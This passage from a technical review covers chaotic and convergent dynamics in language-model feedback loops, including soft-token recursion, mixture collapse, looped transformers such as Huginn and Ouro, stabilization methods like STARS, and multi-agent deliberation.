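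*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* studies perturbations in loops that append to a text, replace it or carry on a dialogue. It also tracks the spread among three runs that have the same start and differ only through random sampling. The spread levelled off or grew mildly in all 11 experiments, and the paper presents this as proof of stability. That conclusion is too strong, because a single rewrite can contain hundreds of token choices, so even chaotic differences may reach their full size within the first round.

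Twin chains would start from two texts that differ by one edit and share the same random numbers in each round. A control pair with identical starting texts and independent random numbers would show how much separation chance alone produces. Twins that enter the same two-step cycle one round out of phase would differ in every later round, even though they had reached the same attractor. Comparing each text with its twin's texts from the same round and the next one would reveal this.

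Random edits can easily miss a boundary between destinations, just as a random sample of substitutions can miss the ones that reverse an answer. Starting from two texts with different destinations is faster. If the texts are 100 edits apart, an experimenter can run a chain from the text halfway between them, keep the half in which the destination changes, and repeat. About seven such chains are enough to find a single edit that changes the destination.

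## Feeding back averaged token embeddings

The smallest possible edit to a text is one token, but the input can change by less if the program feeds back an average of token embeddings instead of choosing one token. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He et al., 2025) proposed this as a way for models to reason. The program feeds back these averages, called soft tokens, while the model works on a problem, and returns to ordinary tokens only for the answer. When multiplying 43 by 34, for example, the model can start with 4 or with 30. A soft token that combines both is meant to let the model follow both paths at once.

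Jones studies a simpler version. The model reads a fixed prompt of 37 tokens, which describes it as an AI talking with another AI, followed by a single vector x. Each step replaces x with

F(x) = Eᵀ softmax(z(x)/T),

where each row of the matrix E is one token's embedding and z(x) is the list of logits. Multiplying the softmax probabilities by Eᵀ averages the embeddings.

The standard tools of chaos theory apply to this loop because its state has a fixed size, the same rule applies at every step, and the rule is smooth, so it has a Jacobian everywhere. An average of embeddings can't leave the region between them, so every orbit is bounded. To establish chaos, an experimenter therefore only has to show that small differences grow and that the orbit doesn't repeat.

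The practical method lacks some of these properties. Its context grows with every step, and it averages the embeddings of only the most probable tokens (Zhang and colleagues tested 5 to 30). The average can jump when one token replaces another on this list. Jones averages over the whole vocabulary to keep the map smooth.

### The derivative of one step

A small change in the logits changes the probabilities p by the matrix (1/T)(diag(p) − ppᵀ). Some models, including Qwen2.5-0.5B, have tied embeddings, which means that they use the same matrix E to read tokens and to compute logits. Their logits are z(x) = E h(x), where h(x) is the final hidden state. If J is the Jacobian of h, the chain rule gives

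DF = Eᵀ · (1/T)(diag(p) − ppᵀ) · E · J = (1/T) Σ_p J.

Σ_p is the covariance matrix of the embedding of a token drawn from p. It is large when the probability is spread over tokens with very different embeddings. J measures how far the final hidden state moves when the input moves, and 1/T scales the result. Without tied embeddings, Σ_p becomes a covariance between input and output embeddings.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only tokens A and B, whose embeddings are a distance of 1 apart. If A has probability p, the factor Σ_p/T multiplies a difference along the line between the embeddings by p(1 − p)/T. The table shows p(1 − p)/T for several temperatures and logit gaps.

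| Temperature | Gap 0 | Gap 0.1 | Gap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.249 | 0.235 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.97 | 0.066 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 0.0045 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The response is always largest at a tie. Lowering the temperature makes this peak higher and narrower until, at temperature zero, the output responds only at the tie, as in greedy decoding. Whether the whole step enlarges a difference also depends on J.

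### Between too hot and too cold

At a high enough temperature, every difference must shrink. Numbers that all lie within an interval of length R have a variance of at most R²/4, so if D is the largest distance between two embeddings, Σ_p stretches no direction by more than D²/4. If J never stretches a difference by more than a factor of L, one step multiplies it by at most D²L/(4T). Above the temperature

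T* = D²L/4,

every step shrinks every difference, and all starting points lead to the same fixed point.

This guarantee starts far above the temperatures at which chaos occurs. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, D is 1.21, but Jones found states where J stretched a difference by a factor of more than 100,000, and T* was at least 2,700 at every steering strength sampled. In four long temperature sweeps without steering, the highest chaotic temperature was about 1.9. We can use the bound to explain why chaos must end, but not to predict the temperature at which it ends, because the bound assumes the worst case at every step.

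At a low temperature, one token usually takes almost all the probability. The covariance then shrinks like exp(−Δ/T), where Δ is the logit gap, and this decay outweighs the growth of 1/T. An orbit that keeps a minimum distance from ties therefore can't be chaotic once the temperature is low enough. Orbits that keep returning to near ties could still be chaotic at low temperatures. In the four sweeps, chaos occurred only at temperatures between 0.63 and 1.9, and behaviour was periodic at many temperatures in that range.

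Competition between tokens isn't enough to cause chaos. If the network passed x straight to the output, the loop would become F(x) = Eᵀ softmax(Ex/T). This is the update rule of a modern Hopfield network, a model of memory that retrieves stored patterns. Jones shows that each update lowers a quantity called the energy, so the loop can't cycle or become chaotic. With tied embeddings, all cycles and chaos therefore depend on the transformer between input and output.

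### How common chaos is

Jones tested fifteen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Llama-3 families, and varied the temperature and the steering. The main steering vector is the average difference between the hidden states for eight philosophical sentences and those for eight neutral ones. At a strength of 0.07, the added vector is 7% as long as a typical hidden state.

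In the table below, a setting is one combination of temperature and steering strength. Every row uses the 300-step test for chaos described earlier, except the first, which counts every setting with an exponent above 0.001 as chaotic.

| Model and range of settings | Chaotic share |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, broad range | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, smaller region | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, detail of that region | 30.1% |
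| Llama-3.3-70B, one region | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, one region | 0.6% |

Jones chose the regions with higher shares for the smallest model after looking at the scans, so the 7% is a better indication of how common chaos is. Some of the chaos is also temporary. It lasted 100,000 steps in 74% of the sampled runs from the detail, as noted earlier, and in 92% of those from the smaller region. Nearly all the other runs fell into a cycle after 600 to 97,500 steps. If the samples are representative, about half of the smaller region and 22% of the detail stayed chaotic for 100,000 steps.

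Temperature alone, without steering, produced chaos in 11 of the 14 models tested on regular grids of temperatures. The meaning of the steering vector seems to matter little, since three random vectors of the same length made 7.6% to 12.5% of settings chaotic, compared with 6.8% for the philosophical vector in the same scan. The prompt mainly affects which settings are chaotic. Across 19 prompts, three of which were only a random vector, 48% of settings were chaotic for at least one prompt, but only 3% were chaotic for at least half of the prompts.

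Larger models are not consistently more stable. Qwen2.5-14B was chaotic at 9 to 17 of 48 temperatures, depending on the prompt, while Qwen2.5-7B was chaotic at 0 to 7. However, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, stabilized where smaller models in its family were chaotic.

To find out how steering causes chaos, Jones split the growth at each step into the part from the network and the part from the softmax and averaging. At the same temperature, the softmax and averaging part was about 13 times larger at chaotic settings than at nearly unsteered ones, while the network part hardly differed. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the logits instead of steering the hidden states also produced chaos, at 3.5% of settings compared with 6.2% for steering. In this small model, steering therefore seems to cause chaos mainly by making more tokens compete.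 The two interventions weren't matched in strength, so these percentages don't measure how much of the effect comes from the output.

### Forecasts from the network's derivatives

At settings between the chaotic ones, the loop settles into cycles whose most probable tokens form a repeating text. One cycle repeats "is it". At a temperature of 0.77, this cycle exists up to a steering strength of about 0.0628, where it meets an unstable cycle of the same length and both disappear, an event mathematicians call a fold.

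Just beyond the fold, orbits still slow down near the place where the cycle used to be. Let u be the position along the direction in which the two cycles met, and count two steps of the loop as one round. A round then changes u by approximately

aε + bu²,

where ε is the distance beyond the fold. When ε is small, u hardly changes near zero, so the orbit needs many rounds to get past. Jones calculated a and b from the network's derivatives, without fitting them to any orbit. For four values of ε, the formula predicted passages of 144, 71, 34 and 14 rounds, and the loop took exactly that long each time.

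Jones then calculated the coefficients at four other folds and fixed 48 forecasts before running the test orbits. Forecasts from a smooth approximation were within one round of the measured time in all of the first 24 cases and 18 of the second 24, or 42 in total. Jones's main forecast for the first half came from applying the formula repeatedly, which succeeded in 23 cases. Because the approximation did better, Jones made it the main forecast for the second half. Some of the tests were easy, because 7 of the first 24 forecasts were for five rounds or fewer.

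The result is still impressive, since the forecasts ranged up to 155 rounds and the six misses, all at one fold, were off by only 3% to 5%. But these orbits started at chosen points inside the slow region or at its entrance. For orbits that enter the region on their own, the formula requires the measured entry point, and its error for a single passage can reach 71%.

Cycles can also double in length. As the steering strength changes, a three-step cycle that writes a blank line, "The" and "existence" grows to 6 steps, then 12, then 24, and eventually gives way to chaos. The logistic map's cycles also double repeatedly as r rises from 3 to about 3.57, where chaos begins. In a large class of maps, the intervals between doublings shrink by a factor that approaches Feigenbaum's constant, 4.6692. Jones followed the language model through nine doublings and found that the last ratio between successive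 intervals was 4.6688. This is strong evidence that the loop behaves almost like a one-dimensional map near this cycle, although its state consists of 896 numbers.

### What the proofs cover

Jones also proved that three cycles exist. The proofs use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain its true value, so rounding can't produce a false result. At one setting, the full 24-layer model has a cycle of eight steps that attracts nearby states. At another, attracting cycles of two and three steps coexist. With the same model, prompt, temperature and steering, the loop can therefore repeat "is it" or "The existence" forever, depending on its starting vector.

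The proven parts of the two basins have radii below 10⁻²⁰⁰, so the proofs don't determine where any ordinary starting point leads. Ordinary numerical calculations suggest that coexistence is common. In one scan, two families of cycles, or chaotic orbits related to them, coexisted at about 20% of settings. None of the proofs covers a chaotic orbit, so the evidence for chaos is entirely numerical.

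Jones is the only author of the October 2026 preprint. AI coding agents wrote and ran the code, checked the results and drafted text under Jones's direction. A separate program that used none of the project's tools gave similar positive exponents at two chaotic settings, which makes a simple programming error less likely. That program came from the same project, so its result isn't an independent replication. The code and records are public.

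### Differences that grow before the text changes

In greedy decoding, a small difference can't compound from token to token until it changes a token. A soft token carries the difference into the next step, where it can grow again. Jones ran a second copy of each of seven chaotic loops, starting it at a distance of 10⁻¹⁰ from the first. Each pair of texts was identical at first and diverged between step 10 and step 151.

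The text may also never diverge. At the 65 settings mentioned earlier, the most probable tokens repeated exactly although the state was chaotic, so the loop would look periodic to anyone who monitored only the text. In the clearest case, a text of seven tokens repeated, and the states formed seven separate groups that the loop visited in a fixed order. Within each group, the most probable token stayed the same, but its probability changed. At the last position, the probability of a double line break varied between 0.235 and 0.254 without repeating in 2,000 steps.

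Such growth can affect the output even without a deliberate perturbation. In the batch-layout test, Jones ran each loop twice in 64-bit arithmetic. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 periodic ones. Repeated runs with the same matrix shapes were identical, which confirms that the differences came from rounding.

The timing also supports exponential growth. A rounding difference of 10⁻¹⁶ must grow by a factor of 10¹⁴ to reach 1% of the state, which takes about 107 steps at an exponent of 0.3. In the chaotic loops, the measured time was typically 0.91 times the time calculated from the loop's exponent and first rounding difference. The contrast between chaotic and periodic loops also held in three larger models, with 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters, where all 68 chaotic loops separated but only 1 of 68 periodic loops did.

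This contrast depends on high precision. In BF16, nearly all loops separated within one or two steps, including the periodic ones. BF16 rounding errors can hide the difference between a loop that amplifies small changes and one that removes them.

### Two loops that share their output

Jones also coupled two copies of the loop by mixing their soft tokens before feeding them back. A share c of each copy's next input comes from the other copy's soft token, and the remaining share, 1 − c, comes from its own. With c = 0 the copies are independent, and with c = 0.5 both receive the same average. Mixing therefore multiplies the difference between the two soft tokens by 1 − 2c. If a single loop has the exponent λ, a small difference therefore grows at the rate

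λ + ln|1 − 2c|

per step. This becomes negative when c exceeds (1 − e^(−λ))/2, so more chaotic loops need stronger coupling to stay together.

In tests at three chaotic settings, the measured growth rates were within 0.051 of the formula's predictions. The coupling needed for the copies to lock together was less predictable. These results are for copies that started close together and ran for 3,000 steps.

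| Exponent of one loop | Predicted threshold for c | Copies locked together from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.098 | 0.046 | 0.04–0.05 |
| 0.196 | 0.089 | 0.15–0.16 |
| 0.437 | 0.177 | 0.22–0.23 |

The threshold describes the average effect along a typical orbit, so even above it, the copies can come near states where differences grow unusually fast and rounding-level differences become visible again. At the setting with an exponent of 0.196, this happened 5 to 10 times in 10,000 steps for couplings just above the threshold. With weak coupling, the copies often settled into a joint cycle but wrote different texts.

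The formula is reliable for identical copies that exchange vectors, but it can't be used for agents that exchange messages. These agents have different, growing contexts, and a small difference in one agent's hidden states doesn't reach the other agent unless it changes a word in the message.

### When one token takes over the mixture

Soft tokens are meant to keep several possibilities open. *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) tests whether they do. In one experiment, a question about colour contained a single vector that averaged the embeddings of three words, with weights of 50%, 25% and 25%. If the words were "blood", "grass" and "sky", a faithful answer would be 50% red, 25% green and 25% blue. The model instead gave the first word's colour an average probability of 99.5% across six sets of words and ten versions of the question.

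Backour compared eight Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models with untrained copies. A score of 1 meant that the final hidden state preserved the proportions of a two-word mixture, and 0 meant that it switched abruptly from one word to the other at 50%. The smallest Qwen model scored 0.63 and the largest 0.13, while their untrained copies scored 0.82 and 0.61. Training therefore accounts for much of the failure to preserve proportions, more so in the bigger models.

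Feedback can destroy a mixture even if the network preserves it perfectly. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B. Let u be the probability of A minus the probability of B, and let Δ_A and Δ_B be the log-odds of A against B when the last token was A or B. If mixing the tokens mixes their logits in the same proportions, the next value is

u′ = tanh((b + L·u)/2),

where L = (Δ_A − Δ_B)/2 and b = (Δ_A + Δ_B)/2. L measures how strongly the next choice depends on the last token, and b measures any general preference for A.

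With b = 0, an even mixture is a fixed point, and the slope there is L/2. If L is above 2, small differences from an even mixture grow until one token dominates. For example, with L = 4, a mixture of 51% A and 49% B becomes 77% A after five steps and 96% A after seven. If L is between 0 and 2, mixtures approach an even one, so the initial difference between the tokens fades. With L = 1, mixtures that start at 70% and 30% A reach 50.6% and 49.4% A after five steps.

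Growth in this formula doesn't lead to chaos when L and b are constant. The function tanh always increases, so with a positive L the orbit moves towards a fixed point without reversing direction. Two mixtures on opposite sides of 50% separate because they are in different basins. The chaotic loops in Jones's study also have competing tokens, but in those loops the full network can move the state back and forth.

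Backour measured L along 50-step runs of two models on 1,000 questions and found that it was mostly above 2. The method favours high values because it takes the top tokens after the previous A and B as the next A and B, so L can't be negative. In a second test, Backour divided the recorded values of L by a temperature and found that growth changed to shrinkage near 2. Backour calculated the mixtures in this test with the same formula, so the result is more a check of the mathematics than of the models.

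### Soft Thinking in use

Zhang and colleagues tested Soft Thinking on three reasoning models with 32 or 70 billion parameters, without any extra training. Compared with ordinary sampled reasoning, it raised average accuracy by 0.48 to 2.48 percentage points and shortened correct answers by up to 22%. Part of the method is a rule called Cold Stop, which ends the reasoning after many confident predictions in a row. Without this rule, the model tended to repeat itself until it reached the length limit. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, QwQ-32B scored 83.3% with Cold Stop and 73.3% without it.

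Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, got worse results with the same software. Both groups report 72.08% on AIME 2024 for ordinary sampling with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. With Soft Thinking, Zhang and colleagues report 76.66%, while Wu and colleagues report 62.00%. The 76.66% equals 23 of 30 problems, which suggests a single run, and Zhang and colleagues report the best-performing settings for Cold Stop. The 62.00% is an average over 32 runs. The claimed improvement in accuracy is therefore uncertain.

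Wu and colleagues also found, across nearly a million reasoning steps in QwQ-32B, that the model's prediction after a soft token was usually almost the same as after the most probable token alone. When they mixed two tokens with weights of 60% and 40%, both continuations were visible in the first two or three layers, but the stronger one dominated in later layers. This agrees with Backour's result and suggests that Soft Thinking usually follows one path, much like greedy decoding. Adding random noise to the mixture improved accuracy.

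### Growing contexts and final answers

Most of Jones's results are for a loop that feeds back only one soft token. Feeding back more made chaos more common. Qwen2.5-7B was chaotic at about a third of the tested temperatures with one soft token, and at more than four-fifths with the last 8 or 16. Real Soft Thinking keeps its whole history, so Jones tested its answers directly by changing the batch layout.

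In a simple version of the method, the smallest model answered 96 two-digit addition problems, first one at a time and then in batches of four. At a temperature of 1, batching changed 56% of its answers, but the model had solved only 23 of the problems when they ran one at a time. At a temperature of about 2.5, it solved 90, and batching changed none of its answers. Batching also changed no answers under greedy decoding.

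Another test used lower precision and 128 new addition problems. Before each soft step, Jones replaced the stored state with one from a reference run, so that rounding differences couldn't accumulate. The share of changed answers fell from 47% to 0.8%. This is good evidence that feedback caused the changes, at least in a procedure that solves few problems.

Soft tokens may not be the main reason, however. With the published settings, the batch layout changed Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 21% of 256 school arithmetic problems. It changed 17.6% when the program fed back only the most probable token at each step, which is too close to 21% to establish a difference. With ordinary greedy reasoning, it changed only 2.3%, but the model also solved 89% of the problems, compared with at most 30% for the soft version.

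Three reasoning models allow a fairer comparison, because they solved 74% to 90% of the problems.

| Model | Answers changed, Soft Thinking | Answers changed, ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.5% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.9% | 21.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Nearly all the changes occurred on problems where at least one run reached its length limit. When both runs finished within the limit, the layout changed 3 of 480 answers with Soft Thinking and none of 477 with ordinary sampling. Jones repeated the test for the first model with a longer reasoning limit and the Cold Stop rule. The layout then changed 8.6% of answers with Soft Thinking and 17.2% with ordinary sampling, so the tests don't show that soft tokens consistently make final answers less repeatable.

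## Models that repeat the same layers

The soft-token loop converts every hidden state into a set of token probabilities before feeding it back into the model. A looped transformer skips this conversion and computes the logits only after its last pass through the repeated block. Reusing the same weights in place of many separate layers saves memory, and users can change the number of passes after training. Rumours that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer drew wide attention to the design, and Raschka (2026) discusses them in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. The published measurements come from small open models.

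*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) sorts most of these models into two families, named after Huginn and Ouro. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, normally makes 32 passes through a block of layers, with ordinary layers before and after it. The loop's state starts as random numbers, and every pass receives the embedded prompt again (input injection). Ouro, with 1.4 or 2.6 billion parameters, starts from the prompt's embeddings and makes four passes. Each pass receives only the previous pass's output.

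### A linear loop

The linear loop h ← Ah + Bx, where h is the state and x is the prompt, shows why injecting the prompt at every pass matters. If A is a single number a and B is 1, the gap between two runs with the same x but different starting states is multiplied by a at each pass. If a is between 0 and 1, the state approaches x/(1 − a), which depends on x but not on the starting state.

| a | Starting difference left after 4 passes | After 32 passes | Shift of the fixed point when x changes by 1 |
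|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | almost nothing | 2 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 3% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 96% | 72% | 100 |
| 1.1 | 146% | 2,100% | no attracting fixed point |

When the state has many numbers, the spectral radius of A (the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues) replaces a. If it is below 1, any starting difference eventually fades, although it may grow at first, as with the earlier matrix that turns (x, y) into (3y, 0.1x). The state approaches the fixed point (I − A)⁻¹Bx, so changing the prompt by Δx moves it by (I − A)⁻¹BΔx.

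Without injection, B is zero, and a linear loop with a spectral radius below 1 takes every prompt to the same state. A nonlinear loop can avoid this by having several fixed points or by stopping before the differences have faded. Growth would make Huginn's output depend on its random starting state. In Ouro, the starting difference is the difference between the prompts, and some of it has to remain for different prompts to give different outputs.

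Nonlinear loops can also be chaotic. In 1988 Haim Sompolinsky and two co-authors analysed large networks of randomly connected units, whose connection matrix has a spectral radius of about g. Activity dies out if g is below 1. If g is above 1, activity grows until the units reach the limits of their response, and very large networks become chaotic. Trained networks are not always chaotic. *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?* (Vakilipourtakalou and Mou, 2020) found no chaos at any stage of training in two kinds of recurrent network that generated text.

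### The exponents of Ouro and Huginn

*Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics*, presented at the 2026 ICML conference, computed the Lyapunov exponents of both models, counting each pass through the loop as one step. Ouro-1.4B was "mildly chaotic", meaning its largest exponent was positive over a finite number of passes, while Huginn converged in every direction.

The analysis also broke down the growth by the parts of each pass. In both models, large expansions and compressions nearly cancel. In Ouro, they occur across 25 sublayers. The effect of its late layers varies greatly by direction, while normalization affects all directions alike, and together they produce a wide range of exponents. In Huginn, the adapter, which merges the injected prompt with the state, and the first block of the loop nearly cancel each other. Convergence depends on the balance between these two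 parts, so injection alone doesn't guarantee it. Huginn's largest exponent, measured at eight stages of training, showed that convergence appeared early and persisted.

Other measurements of Huginn agree. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) found that each pass multiplied a perturbation by 0.892, which would leave about 2.6% of it after 32 passes. The other four configurations it tested had factors above 1. One of them, Sona, had a factor of 1.067, which would enlarge a perturbation by 68% over its eight passes. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) tracked Huginn's attention keys, the vectors that attention compares, and found that their change from one pass to the next fell from 54% to 1.4%.

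*BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) found that the hidden states of Huginn and four models from another looped family, Parcae, similarly changed less from pass to pass. This is weaker evidence of convergence than shrinking perturbations, because a state's steps can keep shrinking without the state ever settling, for example when it moves by 1/n at pass n.

The cause of Huginn's contraction is uncertain. Huginn and Parcae were trained with varying numbers of passes, which favours states that are useful wherever the loop stops. But in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, training with varied depths didn't make another model contract.

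Averages also hide differences between tokens. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counted a token in Huginn as settled once its state changed by less than 2% per pass for the rest of the run. Some later tokens settled before earlier ones, and a token's position had a correlation of only 0.14 with the number of passes it needed to settle.

### Noise that shrinks in Ouro

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) found that Ouro's loop reduced noise added to its state, but only when the noise was weak and only in the first four passes, the number used in training. These limits make the result weaker evidence against a positive exponent, and so does the use of random noise, which lies mostly outside the fastest-growing direction.

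Suppose a state has 2,000 numbers, and each pass enlarges differences along one direction by 10% and shrinks those along all others by 20%. Random noise shrinks to 41% of its original length after four passes and starts growing only after about thirteen. A short experiment with random noise would show the noise shrinking even though the largest exponent is positive.

Under strong noise, models that only carry their state forward kept at most 4% similarity to the undisturbed runs, while those that receive the prompt again kept 53% to 78%. As in the linear example, injection restores information that the state has lost.

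An answer can remain in the hidden state despite contraction. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested Huginn on a sentence about the capital of the country famous for sushi. "Tokyo" was readable in the hidden state by the second or third pass and stayed readable through all 16. Ouro instead loses this kind of content between passes and recomputes it in the next one.

### Orbits without chaos

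*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which introduced Huginn, tracked the states of individual tokens. Many settled at a fixed point, but some circled and others drifted in one direction. The random starting state did not change the kind of path a token followed. Circling was common at words such as "makes" and "thinks", which shape the rest of the response. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also found circling and drifting in layers inside the repeated block, often while other layers had reached fixed points.

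These paths can occur even when nearby runs converge, because a Lyapunov exponent measures how the distance between two runs changes, not the shape of either path. If each pass turns a state by 30 degrees around a fixed point and brings it 5% closer, the state makes 2.7 turns in 32 passes and still has 19% of its original distance to cover. This looks like an orbit on a plot, but the exponent is −0.05. An attracting cycle also has negative exponents. A state that circles forever without repeating has an exponent of zero, so convergence in every direction would rule out this kind of circling, at least for the inputs measured.

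*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) asks whether such motion helps the computation or is only a slowly fading remnant.

### A small language model with a positive exponent

Tomihari and Karakida studied a simpler loop that consists of attention, injection and normalization:

X ← RMSNorm(X + η(C + Attention(X))),

where C is the injected input and η is the step size. They proved that the spectral norm of one pass is at most

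(γ/R) · (1 + η‖J_att‖),

where γ is the largest learned scaling factor, R is a lower limit on the length of each token's state before normalization, and J_att is the Jacobian of attention. The factor 1/R comes from normalization, like the factor 1/S in the earlier formula.

Normalization also limits the growth caused by rotation. Without normalization, a simple rotating update has eigenvalues 1 ± iηω, where ω is the speed of rotation. Their magnitude, √(1 + η²ω²), is above 1, so the state spirals outwards. With ηω = 0.5, the state becomes about six times longer in 16 passes. If all parts rotate at the same speed, normalization divides the state by this magnitude on each pass, which stops the growth.

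On Sudoku puzzles, the most accurate models had exponents around 0.1. Loops designed to lower an energy at every step had negative exponents and lower accuracy. Tomihari and Karakida conclude that the loop works best near the border between convergence and chaos. However, full training was unstable for the energy-based models and those without normalization, so in this comparison they trained those models for one epoch instead of their standard 100. The shorter training may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

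They also trained a language model with 96 million parameters on a small collection of texts. Its largest exponent was 0.196 ± 0.016, or 22% growth per pass. They calculated exponents over only 16 passes, and growth at this rate comes to 23-fold over that span. If differences grew thirtyfold once and then stopped growing, the exponent would be 0.21, so the result doesn't establish that differences keep growing.

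In a separate twin-run test of the architecture, they added noise to the state and followed both runs for 10,000 passes. They report that the distance between the runs grew exponentially. But they recorded it only about every 33 passes. With an exponent of 0.1, a difference would grow 28-fold between records, so the distance would level off within a few records. The test is good evidence of sensitivity but can't confirm the rate. The architecture also has no feed-forward layers, masking or position information, so its exponent may not apply to Ouro.

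### Making the loop stable

Strong contraction makes a loop reliable but limits how long it can store intermediate results. If each pass halves differences in the state, only 3% of a difference remains after five passes, unless the injected prompt recreates it. Huginn's later passes improve its predictions only slightly. *Beyond Depth Truncation* found that halving the number of passes raised prediction error by 0.0018 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 0.2%.

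When a loop contracts weakly or not at all, extra passes can damage a correct answer. In *Depth-recurrent LM probe artifacts*, a public dataset, Ouro-1.4B's accuracy on school arithmetic peaks at four passes and falls almost to zero by 20, when the text degenerates into repetition.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, traced this trade-off to where normalization is applied. They trained small looped models on four-digit addition with four passes. When they normalized only inside the layers, accuracy held for a few passes beyond four, but the state vectors kept getting longer and accuracy then collapsed. When they also normalized after the residual connection, the states stayed bounded but settled at points that gave wrong answers.

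Yang and colleagues describe the growth in the first design as exponential in one passage and linear in another. Linear growth is more plausible, because each pass adds an update computed from a normalized state, which limits the update's size. Growing states alone therefore don't imply a positive Lyapunov exponent.

Earlier work on equilibrium models faced a similar problem. In 2019 Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun proposed solving directly for a loop's fixed point instead of running a set number of passes. In 2021 they stabilized such models by penalizing the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Yang and colleagues consider this too restrictive, since a matrix can have a large norm and a spectral radius below 1. Their method, STARS, tries to limit the spectral radius instead. It varies the number of passes in training and minimizes

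(1 − w) · prediction loss + w · ‖Jv‖²,

where w is 0.1 and v is an estimate of the direction that dominates after many passes. On addition, accuracy stayed at 100% for every number of passes tested. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 64.5 | 67.4 | 55.1 |
| Ouro-1.4B with ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3 | 70.5 | 53.0 |
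| Ouro-1.4B with STARS | 66.9 | 74.2 | 65.6 |

STARS scored 3.7 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning at four passes and 12.6 points higher at eight. Its own score still fell by almost nine points between four and eight passes, so the loop had not settled into a state that preserves the right answers.

The penalty may also not measure what Yang and colleagues intend. They estimate v by applying J once to a random vector. For the matrix that turns (x, y) into (3y, 0.1x), this estimate ranges from 0.1 to 3 depending on the vector, but the spectral radius is 0.55. Part of the benefit may therefore come from limiting how much a pass stretches typical differences, which is closer to what the older penalty does.

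*Parcae* builds a stability condition into the architecture. It derives the condition from a linear approximation of the loop and reports that training converged up to 1.25 times faster than in earlier looped models.

### How long a loop takes to settle

A stable linear part doesn't guarantee that the whole loop settles. *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (Kim, 2026) demonstrates this with tiny networks that had to classify a signal as positive or negative and, in some trials, remember the answer after the signal had gone. All 15 networks in the main comparison reached 100% accuracy, and the linear part of each had a spectral radius of 0.90. But when the signal was strong enough, the full Jacobian could have an eigenvalue of magnitude 1 or more.

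The networks solved the task in different ways, depending mostly on their random starting weights. At one setting, five of ten networks had a fold, where the fixed point for the wrong decision disappears. In another network, that fixed point remained but became unstable, and nearby states began to circle it about once every 42 passes. One network kept both decisions stable throughout the tested range, and three had only one stable state.

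If the signal exceeds the fold by a small amount ε, the state lingers there, as in the soft-token loop, for about

τ = (π/2)/√(gbε)

passes. Kim, like Jones, calculated the coefficients g and b from the network's derivatives. A signal 100 times closer to the fold takes ten times as long. In seven networks, the measured times were on average within 1% of the formula.

The formula also predicts how many problems remain unsettled after N passes. A problem takes more than N passes only if ε is below a limit proportional to 1/N². If ε is spread evenly, doubling the number of passes cuts the unsettled share to a quarter, and a problem still unsettled after N passes needs another N on average. When the number of passes was set so that the formula predicts 1% unsettled, Kim measured 0.7% to 1.1% across the seven networks, with 84,000 problems in total.

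If two signals lie just on either side of a fold, one run keeps the wrong decision and the other eventually leaves it. Their states may be almost identical for many passes, so a loop that stops early would give the same answer to both. Kim's formula doesn't apply to the network whose states circle. For large models it is still a prediction, and counting the passes that individual problems need in a model such as Huginn would test it.

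## Committees of models and tool-using agents

In a looped transformer, a difference can carry over only through the hidden state, but in a committee of models, a changed message can directly affect many later calls. If five agents take turns and each reads the last 15 messages, every message is part of the next 15 calls, or three full rounds. Each reply that changes can then affect the 15 calls after it. As in a random Boolean network, the change tends to spread if each changed message changes more than one later message on average, which here means an average chance above one in 15 per call.

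When models use tools, a difference between two runs can extend beyond the text. A model that only rewrites text can erase an earlier difference by producing the same text in both runs. But if an email agent invites the wrong person to a meeting in one run and not in the other, the runs stay different even if all their later messages match. Tools can also remove differences, because they often return the same result for different inputs. For example, two patches with different variable names may pass the same tests, so the agent receives the same report in both runs.

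### Five agents and twenty rounds

*Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) studied committees of five agents that discussed 12 policy questions on subjects such as immigration, health care and AI governance. In each of 20 rounds, every agent wrote a short argument and a preference vector, which had one number for each option (usually three) and added up to 1. Each call included the last 15 arguments and a table of all the agents' latest preferences. At the end the agents voted in private, and another model counted the votes.

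They ran most conditions about 20 times at temperature zero. For each run i, they averaged the five preference vectors in round t to get p_i(t). The mean distance between R runs is

D(t) = (2/(R(R − 1))) · Σ ‖p_i(t) − p_j(t)‖,

summed over all pairs of runs. Their empirical exponent is the slope of ln D(t) from round 3 to round 20.

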